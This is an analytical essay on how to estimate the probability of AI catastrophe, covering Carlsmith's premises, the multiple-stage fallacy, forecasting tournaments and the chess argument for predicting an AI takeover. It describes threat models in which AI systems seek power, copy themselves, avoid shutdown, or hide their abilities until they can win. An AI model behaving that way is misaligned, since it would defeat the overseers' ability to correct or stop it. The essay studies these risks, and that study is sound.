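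His reasons for doubt are also general. He gave the fourth premise a 35% chance of being false, partly because he expected smaller failures to serve as warnings and because companies have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. On the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far less than humanity losing all its power.

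Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the overall probability to more than 10%. Raising the first five figures only slightly, to 75%, 90%, 45%, 75% and 45%, brings it to almost 10%, and few people could say with confidence that 40% is more accurate than 45%.

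He also invited readers to substitute their own figure for the first premise. Someone who now thinks such systems are 95% likely by 2070, and changes nothing else, gets 7.5%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six "stages of doom" that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* describes one as the point when voters began to examine his strengths and weaknesses, and another as a final attempt by party leaders to stop him. Silver put Trump's chance of surviving each stage at 50%, giving him a 1 in 64 chance overall, or just under 2%. Trump won the nomination. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that Silver then wrote, "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

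One wrong forecast isn't strong evidence against a method, since things with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. But the calculation had a flaw that people could have found beforehand. NECSI's *A Lesson in the Errors of Statistical Thinking* points out that every candidate faced hurdles, not only Trump. If each of the 17 main candidates had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, their chances of winning the nomination would have added up to only 27%, yet the party was almost certain to nominate one of them.

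The multiple-stage fallacy is making an event look improbable by splitting it into many stages and multiplying probabilities that are each set too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named it, gives three reasons people do this. They don't revise their later estimates enough when they imagine an early stage succeeding. They overlook other ways of reaching the result. They also avoid probabilities near 100%, so each extra stage lowers the final estimate.

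The first reason is easiest to see in an extreme case. Suppose half the students in a class pass all six of their exams and the other half fail all six. A teacher who doesn't know which half a student is in should give her a 50% chance of passing the first exam and the same chance of passing all six, because anyone who passes one passes the rest. Multiplying six 50% chances together would give less than 2%. Trump's hurdles were less closely linked, but a candidate who had cleared three of them was probably stronger than Silver had assumed, and so more likely to clear the fourth.

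The third reason matters most when there are many stages. If an event has a 90% chance and someone splits it into 12 stages, the stages must average 99.1% to give the right answer. A forecaster who cautiously puts each at 95% ends up with 54%.

A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog faced this criticism over his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thought there was a 10% chance that nobody would ever build superintelligent agents. If somebody did, he gave a 70% chance that ordinary training would make them safe enough. If it didn't, he gave a 70% chance that better methods would succeed, then a 60% chance that a near miss would lead people to shut the systems down, and finally a 20% chance that the AI would be unable to defeat humanity. Disaster requires all five to go the other way:

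0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026, or 2.6%.

The blogger knew about the fallacy and argued that he had avoided it because each figure already assumed that the earlier safeguards had failed. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, an alignment researcher replies that he may have meant to account for those failures without doing it well. For example, the third figure gives better methods a 70% chance of success if ordinary training has failed. But that failure would mean that aligning AI is harder than the blogger expected, which is a reason to trust the better methods less. Lowering their chance of success to 40% doubles the total to 5.2%. The blogger could answer that the figure need not fall, because a failure would also make people work harder on those methods, but he would need to give some reason for leaving it so high.

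The researcher also notes that the estimate leaves out some routes, such as people gradually losing their influence to AI systems that outcompete them, or a person using an obedient AI to carry out an atrocity. However, the blogger had estimated the probability of deliberate misuse separately, at 8%, three times his figure for misaligned AI.

Splitting survival into stages can also make a danger look too large. The researcher imagines someone who says that humanity must survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and that a 99% chance of survival seems reasonable for any one year. The chance of surviving the whole century is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of disaster appears to be 63%. The method makes an outcome look less likely when the forecaster splits it into stages, whether that outcome is disaster or survival.

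### In defence of multiplying

Carlsmith discussed these biases in his report, and in an appendix he rewrote his argument with three premises instead of six. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check, because he was used to thinking about the original six and had tried to keep his answers consistent.

His main reply is that some events do depend on many conditions, and a forecaster who refuses to divide up a claim may hide how many must hold for it to be true. A forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% without further analysis, but accepts that all six of Carlsmith's premises are necessary, must give those premises an average probability of about 89%. If she would put the third premise lower when asked about it alone, she has to raise the others or lower her total.

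Yudkowsky's other example of the fallacy was an estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman, who made the estimate, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up. He thinks that such a model makes a forecaster work through the steps and helps with the planning fallacy, people's habit of expecting plans to go more smoothly than they do. He also makes the good point that two examples, one of them about an event whose outcome is still unknown, cannot show that the method usually fails.

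Yudkowsky's second reason, about other routes, does apply to Carlsmith's figure, as Carlsmith acknowledged. A company might deploy a dangerous system without strong incentives, for example out of scientific curiosity. If the six estimates are right, his 5% is therefore a lower bound on the chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He thought the missing cases might add a percentage point or two.

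The opposite error is to make an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen and giving each a probability that is slightly too high. Suppose someone names ten independent routes to a loss of control and gives each 10%, because 10% sounds modest. The chance of at least one is then 65%. If the right figure for each was 2%, that chance should have been 18%. People who make this mistake often don't calculate the total. They say there are many ways for things to go wrong and leave listeners to conclude that something surely will.

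### When pathways share steps

Critics of AI risk arguments tend to stress how many steps have to happen on any one pathway, while defenders tend to stress how many pathways there are. Both can be right about the same case, and the overall probability then depends on how many steps the pathways share.

Take a pathway with six steps, each with an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole pathway is 0.8⁶, or 26%. Now suppose there are five such pathways and they are independent of each other. The chance that at least one runs to its end is

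1 − (1 − 0.26)⁵ = 0.78, or 78%.

Suppose instead that all five pathways begin with the same four steps and differ only in the last two. The chance that all four shared steps happen is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If they do, each pathway has a 64% chance of completing its last two steps, and the chance that at least one of the five succeeds is more than 99%. The overall chance is 0.41 × 0.99, or 41%.

| Steps that all five pathways share | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
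|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one | 78% | 69% | 59% | 50% | 41% | 33% | 26% |

Forecasters will overestimate the danger if they count pathways without noticing the steps those pathways share, and underestimate it if they examine only one pathway. In the case with four shared steps, the probability is 41%, but the first mistake gives 78% and the second gives 26%.

Shared steps also determine how much a safeguard reduces the risk. If the pathways are independent, blocking one completely only reduces the total from 78% to 70%. If they share four steps, halving the chance of any shared step halves the total. Carlsmith's first premise, that the AI systems in question can be built, is a shared step because his whole argument depends on it. Sauvik Das doubts another shared step, that AI can improve itself beyond human control.

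A shared step helps the sceptic's case only if it is doubtful. If the four shared steps each had a 99% chance, the total would be about 95%, and it would matter little that all four were necessary. So the two sides need to agree on which conditions the pathways share and then argue about how likely those conditions are. Whether there are many pathways beyond the shared conditions is a separate question, which depends on what a capable AI system would have reason to do.

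### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

So far, all the calculations assume that the argument behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for dropping that assumption. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the chance if it has a flaw. Then

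P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that it is flawed. If it is flawed, she thinks the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million. Her total estimate should be just over that, about a thousand times higher than the report's, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

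One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance that a paper is wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of medical journals which estimated that if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted. A paper can also be wrong without anyone retracting it. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong.

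They suggest estimating the chance of a flaw by asking separately whether the background theory is good enough, whether the model fits the case, and whether the calculations are right. In an argument about AI, the theory might be that capable systems tend to seek power, and the model might be a list of premises like Carlsmith's. Say a reader gives the theory and the model each an 80% chance of being good enough, and the calculations a 99% chance of being right. The argument then has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.99, or 63%, chance of being sound. The table shows how this affects three claims, depending on how dangerous she thinks AI would be if the argument were flawed.

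| Claimed risk if the argument is sound | Total, if the risk is 1% when the argument is flawed | Total, if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| 95% | 61% | 64% |

A claimed probability of 5% barely changes, while the very low one at least quadruples and the very high one falls by about a third. Someone who argues that AI is almost certainly safe, or almost certainly fatal, therefore relies much more on the argument having no flaw than someone who argues for a probability in between.

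The formula doesn't give the probability of catastrophe if the argument is wrong. Estimating it poses the same problem as assigning a probability to "something else" at the end of a list, and guessing a value doesn't reduce the reader's uncertainty. A second, independent argument would help more. If two arguments for safety each have a one in ten chance of being flawed, independently of each other, the chance that both are flawed is one in a hundred.

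### Asking for one overall figure

A forecaster can ask many people for their overall judgement instead of multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did this with 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were experts in fields such as AI and biosecurity, and others were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. They argued in teams and earned money for persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

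Few people changed their minds. Some participants later said they had lost motivation, or that written comments were a poor way to discuss such complicated questions. People who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give them for engineered diseases and nuclear war. This suggests that part of the disagreement is about how dangerous the world is in general rather than about AI.

The wording of a question can also change the estimates. A commenter on the announcement pointed to a survey of the public from the same project, in which people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds (such as 1 in 1,000) instead of a percentage. One of the institute's staff replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less affected, though he didn't know by how much. The group AI Impacts found a smaller effect in its late 2023 survey of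 2,778 AI researchers. The median chance they gave for future AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, was 5%. Researchers asked a narrower version, in which this happened because humans were unable to control the AI, gave a median of 10%. The narrower event cannot be more probable, so this looks like the conjunction fallacy again.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI to find out why the two groups disagreed. The participants read, talked and forecast together for eight weeks. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The final estimates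 still differed by a factor of more than 160.

The institute found moderate evidence that the disagreement did not come from people failing to listen to each other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also put the chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 at about 90%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

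The deeper disagreement was about what counts as a good reason. The concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived, and was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics thought first of how slowly the world usually changes and wanted real demonstrations, so a more careful version of Carlsmith's argument would probably not have moved them much.

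The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether, by 2030, an evaluator such as METR would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Still, sceptics said they would change their estimates in response to real-world demonstrations, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was closer to such a demonstration than anything available to them in 2023.

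The sceptics' 0.12% is low partly because the institute's question counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or almost no economy. It excluded a future in which people lose control of AI for good but live in comfort. Carlsmith's question covers that case, so his 5% is hard to compare with the sceptics' figure. When the institute asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

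### Checking the forecasters

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, including several on AI. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by then, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across this and three other tests of AI, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

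The other results don't favour the people who worry about AI, though this one may seem to. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also reports no link between how accurate people had been and how much long-term danger they saw. The better forecasters disagreed about extinction as much as the worse ones did, so an observer can't settle the question by trusting the more accurate group. Individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, though taking the median of everyone's forecasts clearly improved accuracy.

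Forecasters can misjudge how fast AI will progress and still be right about how dangerous it is. In the 2023 study, the sceptics expected very capable AI this century and still thought a catastrophe unlikely. If such systems arrive sooner than expected, the sceptics might bring their dates forward but keep most of their reasons for optimism.

Newer work concentrates on questions with checkable answers. The institute has announced a panel of experts who will forecast AI progress repeatedly over several years, and the next group of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. Such questions can show who understands the pace of AI, but they give much less evidence about whether people would keep control of what they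 built.

### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, that governments should not base decisions on such estimates. They see only three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. The first is to count how often similar things have happened, as a car insurer does with accidents, but nothing similar to an AI takeover has ever happened. The second is to derive the probability from a well-tested theory, but nobody has such a theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, which they regard as a guess that looks more scientific because it is expressed as a number.

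A forecaster can reply that she has a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such a record is weak evidence that her estimates for very unlikely events are accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 20 independent events a 10% chance, another gives each a 1% chance, and none of them happens. That result had a 12% chance if the first forecaster was right and an 82% chance if the second was. It favours the second, but not by enough to rule out the first, even though their estimates differ tenfold. Forecasts of human extinction will never be tested on nearly that many events, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened.

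They also argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, especially if the restriction is burdensome and affects some people more than others. An expert's private sense that the risk is 10% doesn't meet that standard, because someone who disagrees has no way to find the mistake in it.

The institute's two studies support much of this. In the 2023 study, the probability estimates of two groups of careful people still differed by more than a hundredfold after eight weeks of discussion. In the tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy gave no reason to prefer one view of long-term danger to another. The political argument is weaker against Carlsmith, who published each of his premises with his reasons, so critics can identify the premise they think is wrong, as reviewers of his report have done.

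Carlsmith responds to general scepticism about forecasting by arguing that people bet on the future when they act, even if they never state a probability. A government that lets companies build more capable systems without new rules is acting as if the danger were small enough to accept. Anyone who rejects a 10% estimate as too unreliable to justify a rule should also reject a 0.1% estimate as a reason to do without one. He also thinks a rough number communicates better than a phrase such as "significant risk", which one reader may take to mean 1% and another 30%.

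Narayanan and Kapoor can accept most of that reply. They don't claim that the risk is zero, and they recommend policies that would be worthwhile whether it is high or low. One sceptic in the 2023 study said the policy response should be the same for a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying, since both were far too high. The blogger who arrived at 2.6% called his own figure insane and wanted the world to do much more. The exact number matters little to people who think like this, but it matters a great deal when considering an expensive measure such as a long halt to AI development, which might be justified at 25% and not at 0.1%.

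### Ranges in place of single numbers

Another response to unreliable probabilities is to hold an imprecise credence, which is a range of probabilities, without treating any figure within it as the right one. *Should you go with your best guess?* defends this view and gives the example of a person considering whether pausing AI development would make a catastrophe more or less likely. A pause might give safety researchers time to catch up, or it might give less careful developers time to overtake the others. After much thought, she doesn't believe that either effect is more likely or that the two are equally likely.

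Her position differs from thinking that the odds are even. If she thought they were exactly even, any small piece of new evidence should tip her one way. Suppose the number of signatures on a letter in favour of a pause rises from 34,000 to 40,000. Someone at exactly 50% should now lean slightly towards the pause, but she can reasonably say that the extra signatures don't resolve anything she was unsure about. A range like hers also differs from a margin of error, which surrounds a best estimate.

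Under the maximality rule, someone with imprecise credences should prefer one option to another only if it has the better expected result at every probability in her range. Suppose a loss of control would do 100 units of harm, and a safety measure would halve the chance of it. The measure's expected benefit is then 50 units multiplied by the risk. Someone who can find no reason to trust either side of the 2023 study might hold a range from 0.12% to 20%, which puts the benefit between 0.06 and 10 units. If the measure's drawbacks amount to 0.05 units, she should support it, because the benefit is larger even at the sceptics' figure. If they amount to 2 units, the benefit is larger only when the risk is above 4%, and maximality doesn't determine whether she should support it.

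She still has to decide, but according to the essay, once she has learned all she can from the probabilities, she can choose on other grounds rather than use her best guess. She might, for example, support the rule because she thinks companies have no right to impose such a risk on people who haven't agreed to it. If she instead picked 5% because she felt she had to pick something, her decision would depend on a number she had no good reason to choose.

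Critics can also say that the ends of the range are as arbitrary as a single figure, since the bottom could as easily be 0.05% as 0.12%. The essay concedes that any exact boundary is somewhat arbitrary but holds that a range is still less arbitrary than a point. That is true of the belief, though less so of the decision, since a small change at the bottom of the range can determine whether a rule with small drawbacks passes. If the bottom were 0.05%, the safety rule would be worth only 0.025 units there, and someone who had supported it despite drawbacks of 0.05 units could no longer decide from the range whether to support it.

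The most serious problem with a wide range is that it permits too much. With a range from 0.12% to 20%, maximality allows a government either to adopt the rule that costs 2 units or to reject it. Two officials with the same evidence and range could do opposite things, and neither would be making a mistake. Defenders of imprecise credences accept this but reply that a precise number would only hide how little the evidence settles. A legislator voting on the rule will want to know whether any evidence could narrow the range, and the 2023 study found few questions that would be answered before 2030 and narrow it by much.

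## Can the outcome be predicted when the path cannot?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think people can be much surer about the danger from AI than either group in the 2023 study was. They accept that nobody can trace the path to a loss of control, but they are confident about the outcome, and they use chess to explain how someone can be sure of a result without being sure of the steps.

### Hard calls and easy calls

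*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides predictions into hard calls and easy calls. In a passage quoted in *Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that it is very difficult to predict when things will happen, or who will do them and in what order. They write that other aspects of the future are predictable, and that "competent futurism is built around knowing the difference".

Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that hard calls are predictions about details that a small change in the world could alter, while easy calls are predictions about the state a system will settle into whatever route it takes. An ice cube in a cup of water will melt, though nobody can predict how its molecules will move. Yudkowsky and Soares put a loss of control among the easy calls. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) calls it "the default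 outcome of building superhuman AI". The claim is conditional on somebody building such a system, so they don't have to predict who will build it or when.

*Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, says that the path in the Sable story depends on many things that are hard to predict, but that an outcome can be more predictable than the path when many paths lead to it.

*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any human. A person could not predict its moves, because that would require playing as well as it does, but could easily predict that it would win. According to the article, the same should hold for AI systems acting in the real world. The smarter the system, the harder it is to predict exactly what it will do, and the easier it is to predict that it will get what it is aiming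 for. Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unsure of a capable agent's next action while being confident of the result it will reach.

A human spectator can predict the result of a chess game without predicting the moves, even though the moves determine the result. With unlimited computing power, she could work out her beliefs about the result from her beliefs about the moves. She can't do this because she doesn't know what most moves will lead to. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a stronger player as one who knows more of these consequences. So when Stockfish makes a move that she thought was poor, she learns something about the position, usually that the move was better than she had realised.

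### From strength to a prediction

Chess players have a formula for this kind of confidence. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating based on past results. If one player's rating is d points higher than her opponent's, her expected score per game is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives the stronger player 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. For a lead of 800 points, the calculation is

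1 ÷ (1 + 10⁻²) = 1 ÷ 1.01 = 0.99.

Over 100 games, the stronger player should score about 99 points, perhaps with 98 wins and two draws.

The formula takes no account of openings or sacrifices, so someone who knows nothing about chess can use it to predict the winner. This works because other people have recorded the results of many games, played under the same rules by players whose strength changes slowly.

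### An opponent that moves at random

Unpredictable moves alone don't justify confidence in a result. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a spectator writes down how likely she thinks each legal move is. RandomBlue picks its moves at random using her probabilities, so if she gives a knight move a 30% chance, RandomBlue plays it 30% of the time. She is therefore exactly as unsure of RandomBlue's next move as of Deep Blue's. But she expects Deep Blue to win, and she has no reason to expect that of RandomBlue.

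Suppose that on each turn she assigns a total probability of 2% to moves that would in fact lose the game. Over 40 moves, RandomBlue has a 55% chance of playing at least one of them, while Deep Blue would detect most of these mistakes and avoid them. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she should expect a worse result than before, because the move probably has a strength she missed. If RandomBlue makes such a move, it has probably blundered, and she should expect to win sooner.

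Even if nobody can predict what a superintelligence will do, it doesn't follow that it will probably take control. An AI that acted unpredictably and had no consistent aim might be dangerous in the way a faulty machine is, but nobody could be confident that its actions would lead to a takeover. We can be confident that Deep Blue will win at chess because we know its aim and how well it plays.

### What the inference needs

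To predict the winner without predicting the moves, a spectator needs four things to be true:

- The agent aims at the outcome. Stockfish chooses its moves for their chance of winning.
- The conflict is real. In chess, one player can win only if the other loses.
- Somebody has measured how strong both sides are in this kind of contest.
- The weaker side has no advantage big enough to make up for the difference in skill.

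Predicting an outcome doesn't always require knowing exactly what the agent wants. In an Arbital thought experiment, people find a giant alien machine with superconducting cables in it. They could infer that its builders were highly capable and wanted to move electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. It may likewise be possible to predict an outcome without knowing an AI's final goal, if almost any goal would give the AI a reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. That condition is the thesis of instrumental convergence, and applying the chess argument to AI requires it or something like it.

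### Starting without a piece

Chess players can test how much extra material makes up for a lack of skill by removing one of the stronger player's pieces before the game. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimates the rating of AlphaZero, a chess program DeepMind announced in 2017, at about 3,500, a typical grandmaster's at about 2,500, and the value of a pawn at about 200 points. Losing its queen should cut AlphaZero's effective strength to about 1,500. The grandmaster would then have a 1,000-point lead and an expected score of 0.997.

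The same arithmetic is much less reassuring for a knight, which players usually value at three pawns. Without one, the program would drop 600 points to about 2,900 and should still score 0.91 against the example's grandmaster. But in 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon won a six-game match 5–1 against the program Komodo, which started each game without a knight. If the estimate were right, and the players' ratings were close to those in the example, Smerdon should have scored about half a point in total. Six games are not many, but they suggest that a knight is worth far more than 600 points at that level.

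Smaller handicaps didn't help people as much. In 2016 Komodo gave Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, a different small advantage in each of four games, such as an extra pawn, and still won the match 2.5–1.5. Later programs have also needed less material to win. Developers trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play with a piece missing from the start. These versions choose moves that people find hard to answer, even if a perfect opponent would not, and they have beaten grandmasters after starting without a knight, at least in fast games.

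These results support both sides of the argument about AI. They show that a player with a large enough head start beats a much more skilful opponent, and people would begin any conflict with AI holding nearly everything of value, including the power stations, the factories and the armies. But nobody knew how much an extra knight was worth against a computer until people played the games, and the answer changed once developers trained a program for that situation. No one has played such games against a superintelligence, so nobody knows how much our head start would help. It may also shrink before any conflict starts, because companies profit from the access they give AI systems to money, software and equipment.

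Skill may also matter more in the real world than it does in chess. A commenter on the AlphaZero essay suggested comparing games with more and more possible strategies. A person can draw against a perfect machine at noughts and crosses, but needs an extra piece to do so at chess. If the trend continues, an even larger head start might not be enough in the real world. The essay draws the opposite lesson, because AlphaZero mostly did what good human players do, only better and more consistently, and still lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish.

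### Chemicals, atoms and the climate

Defenders of the chess argument also point to science, where people often predict how a process will end without knowing the path it will take. Each of these predictions has some support, which differs from case to case.

Chemists can predict the outcome of a reaction without tracing its path. Two chemicals may react through unstable intermediate forms that last a tiny fraction of a second and are very hard to observe. Chemists can still calculate the final mixture, because the laws of thermodynamics mean that a reaction at constant temperature and pressure proceeds towards the state with the lowest free energy, and they can look up the free energy of each substance in a table. But the calculation doesn't show how long the reaction will take. Graphite is more stable than diamond under ordinary conditions, so a diamond should eventually turn into graphite,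 but the change is too slow to matter in practice.

Nobody can predict when a given radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it survives for an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. Physicists can say this because they have counted decays among vast numbers of identical atoms and found that an atom's chance of decaying in the next minute doesn't depend on its age. The risk from AI may not stay constant in this way. If the chance of losing control were 2% in the first year and people learned enough to halve it every year after that, the total risk over all future years would stay below 4%.

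Climate scientists predict averages instead of the weather on particular days, using models they have checked against real events. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, modellers predicted that the Earth would cool by about half a degree, and it did. Their projections for the end of the century also depend on assumptions about future emissions, just as Yudkowsky and Soares's claim depends on somebody building a superintelligence.

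Nobody has a law of this kind for what happens after people build a superintelligence, or a count of earlier cases, or a model that has passed such tests. The claim could still be true, but without such evidence these examples show only that an outcome can sometimes be easier to predict than the path to it. They give no reason to think that AI is such a case. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, made this objection in an online discussion of Yudkowsky's and Soares's views. He agreed that endpoints are sometimes easier to predict but had seen no compelling reason to expect one particular end state that hardly depends on how people develop the technology. Even if there were such a state, he said, someone would still have to show that everybody dies in it.

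### Explaining by the sequence or by the process

Philosophers of science have studied a similar distinction in explanations of past events. In 1983 Elliott Sober used the example of the biologist R. A. Fisher's explanation of why so many species have about as many males as females. Suppose 100 males and 200 females produce 600 young. Each of the young has one father and one mother, so the average male has six offspring and the average female has three. Parents who tend to have sons will then have more grandchildren, and males become more common until the advantage disappears. If males outnumber females, the reverse happens. Fisher's explanation doesn't need the history of any actual population, because almost any starting ratio leads to the same result.

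Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit described a closed flask that cracks when the water inside boils. Some particular molecule broke the glass, but the water's temperature also explains the crack, because at that temperature one molecule or another was almost certain to break it. Kim Sterelny later called these two kinds of explanation actual-sequence and robust-process explanations. An actual-sequence explanation traces the events that led to a result. A robust-process explanation identifies conditions that would have produced the result even if many of those events had gone differently, and a result of this kind is called a robust outcome.

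An actual-sequence explanation of the First World War traces the events from the assassination in Sarajevo through the ultimatums and mobilisations that followed. In a robust-process explanation, rival alliances and an arms race would have led to a general war sooner or later, even if the archduke had survived. The second explanation may be right, but it is easy to believe in hindsight. The same powers got through crises over Morocco in 1905 and 1911 without a general war, and the United States and the Soviet Union spent more than 40 years in an arms race without fighting each other directly. Anyone who claims that certain conditions make an outcome inevitable has to account for cases where those conditions were present but the outcome didn't happen.

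Yudkowsky and Soares offer a robust-process account of something that hasn't happened yet, so they have to show beforehand that the process is robust. Fisher's account shows that this is possible in principle. Biologists could check its assumptions in living animals and look at species where those assumptions don't hold. In some fig wasps, for instance, brothers compete to mate with their sisters, so a mother gains little from extra sons. The theory implies that she should have many more daughters than sons, which is what biologists find. Anyone with a theory about superintelligence would have to find similar tests among existing systems.

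### Who is playing against whom?

In the same discussion, Barnett asked several questions about the chess argument. Why should building an advanced AI start a zero-sum game, in which one side can gain only what the other loses? Why would there be just two players, all humans on one side and all AI systems on the other? Is the AI an agent at all, and if so, does it want to win or does it want something else? Does winning mean getting more resources than people have, or killing everyone? He thought the argument became much weaker once someone filled in these details.

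His question about the number of players is especially damaging to the analogy, because Elo ratings cover contests between two sides. In a contest among many, the strongest may lose because the others combine against it, or it may have more to gain from trading with them than from fighting them. If some AI systems helped people restrain others, it would no longer be obvious which side corresponded to Stockfish. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that AI systems might find it easier to cooperate with each other than with people, and that competition for the same land and energy would make the conflict real. These answers may be right, but they are separate claims about AI, and Stockfish's strength at chess is not evidence for them.

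His question about what counts as winning separates loss of control from extinction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, said in the discussion that he put the chance of literal extinction below 50% but the chance of something comparably bad above 50%. Someone can therefore accept that the stronger side would end up in charge and still be unsure what it would do with everyone else, which chess can't show because a game ends at checkmate.

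### What the end implies about the middle

Barnett also complained that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares is president, rarely predict anything new about what will happen before the catastrophe. He was responding to Yudkowsky's remark that endpoints are easier to predict than the points in between. Barnett thought this reversed the usual pattern in forecasting without good reason.

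Another participant argued more carefully that a correct theory of how something ends usually predicts some of what happens on the way, though not all of it. An astronomer who knows that an asteroid will hit the Earth may not know its colour, but she can say where it will appear in the sky next month. People who predicted Covid-19 infections five months ahead also had a figure for two months ahead, and climate scientists who estimate temperatures for 2100 also have estimates for 2040 and 2070. Likewise, someone confident that superintelligent AI would take control should expect something specific from the AI systems of the next few years.

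Leonardo da Vinci expected people to fly because birds do. He was right, centuries before anyone built an aeroplane, but his design was wrong and he could not have predicted the steps in between. An atom gives no sign that it is about to decay. One participant accepted the general point but thought that even a correct theory might not give dates, and that the clearest warning signs might come too late to act on.

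In chess, expected scores rise gradually with strength, from 0.76 at a rating lead of 200 points to 0.91 at 400 and 0.99 at 800. The chess argument therefore implies that if AI systems become stronger gradually and have aims that conflict with people's, they should start to win some small contests before they can win a decisive one. The main objection is that a capable system would hide its abilities and wait. That is possible, but a system that is not yet very good at hiding should sometimes get caught.

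Physics also limits the possible paths. The AlphaZero essay notes that any AI that wanted to change the world on a large scale would need energy from known sources, such as the sun or uranium, and a way to move it to where it was needed. People can look for signs of these even if they don't know the path.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett later made the complaint at length with Erdil and Besiroglu, the other founders of Mechanize, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They have a stake in the question, since their critics say the company's work will destroy the world. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory supported by evidence, not for an actual unfriendly superintelligence. They consider a theory of how AI systems learn "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligences but none about earlier systems, meaning that no observation could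 count against it before it was too late.

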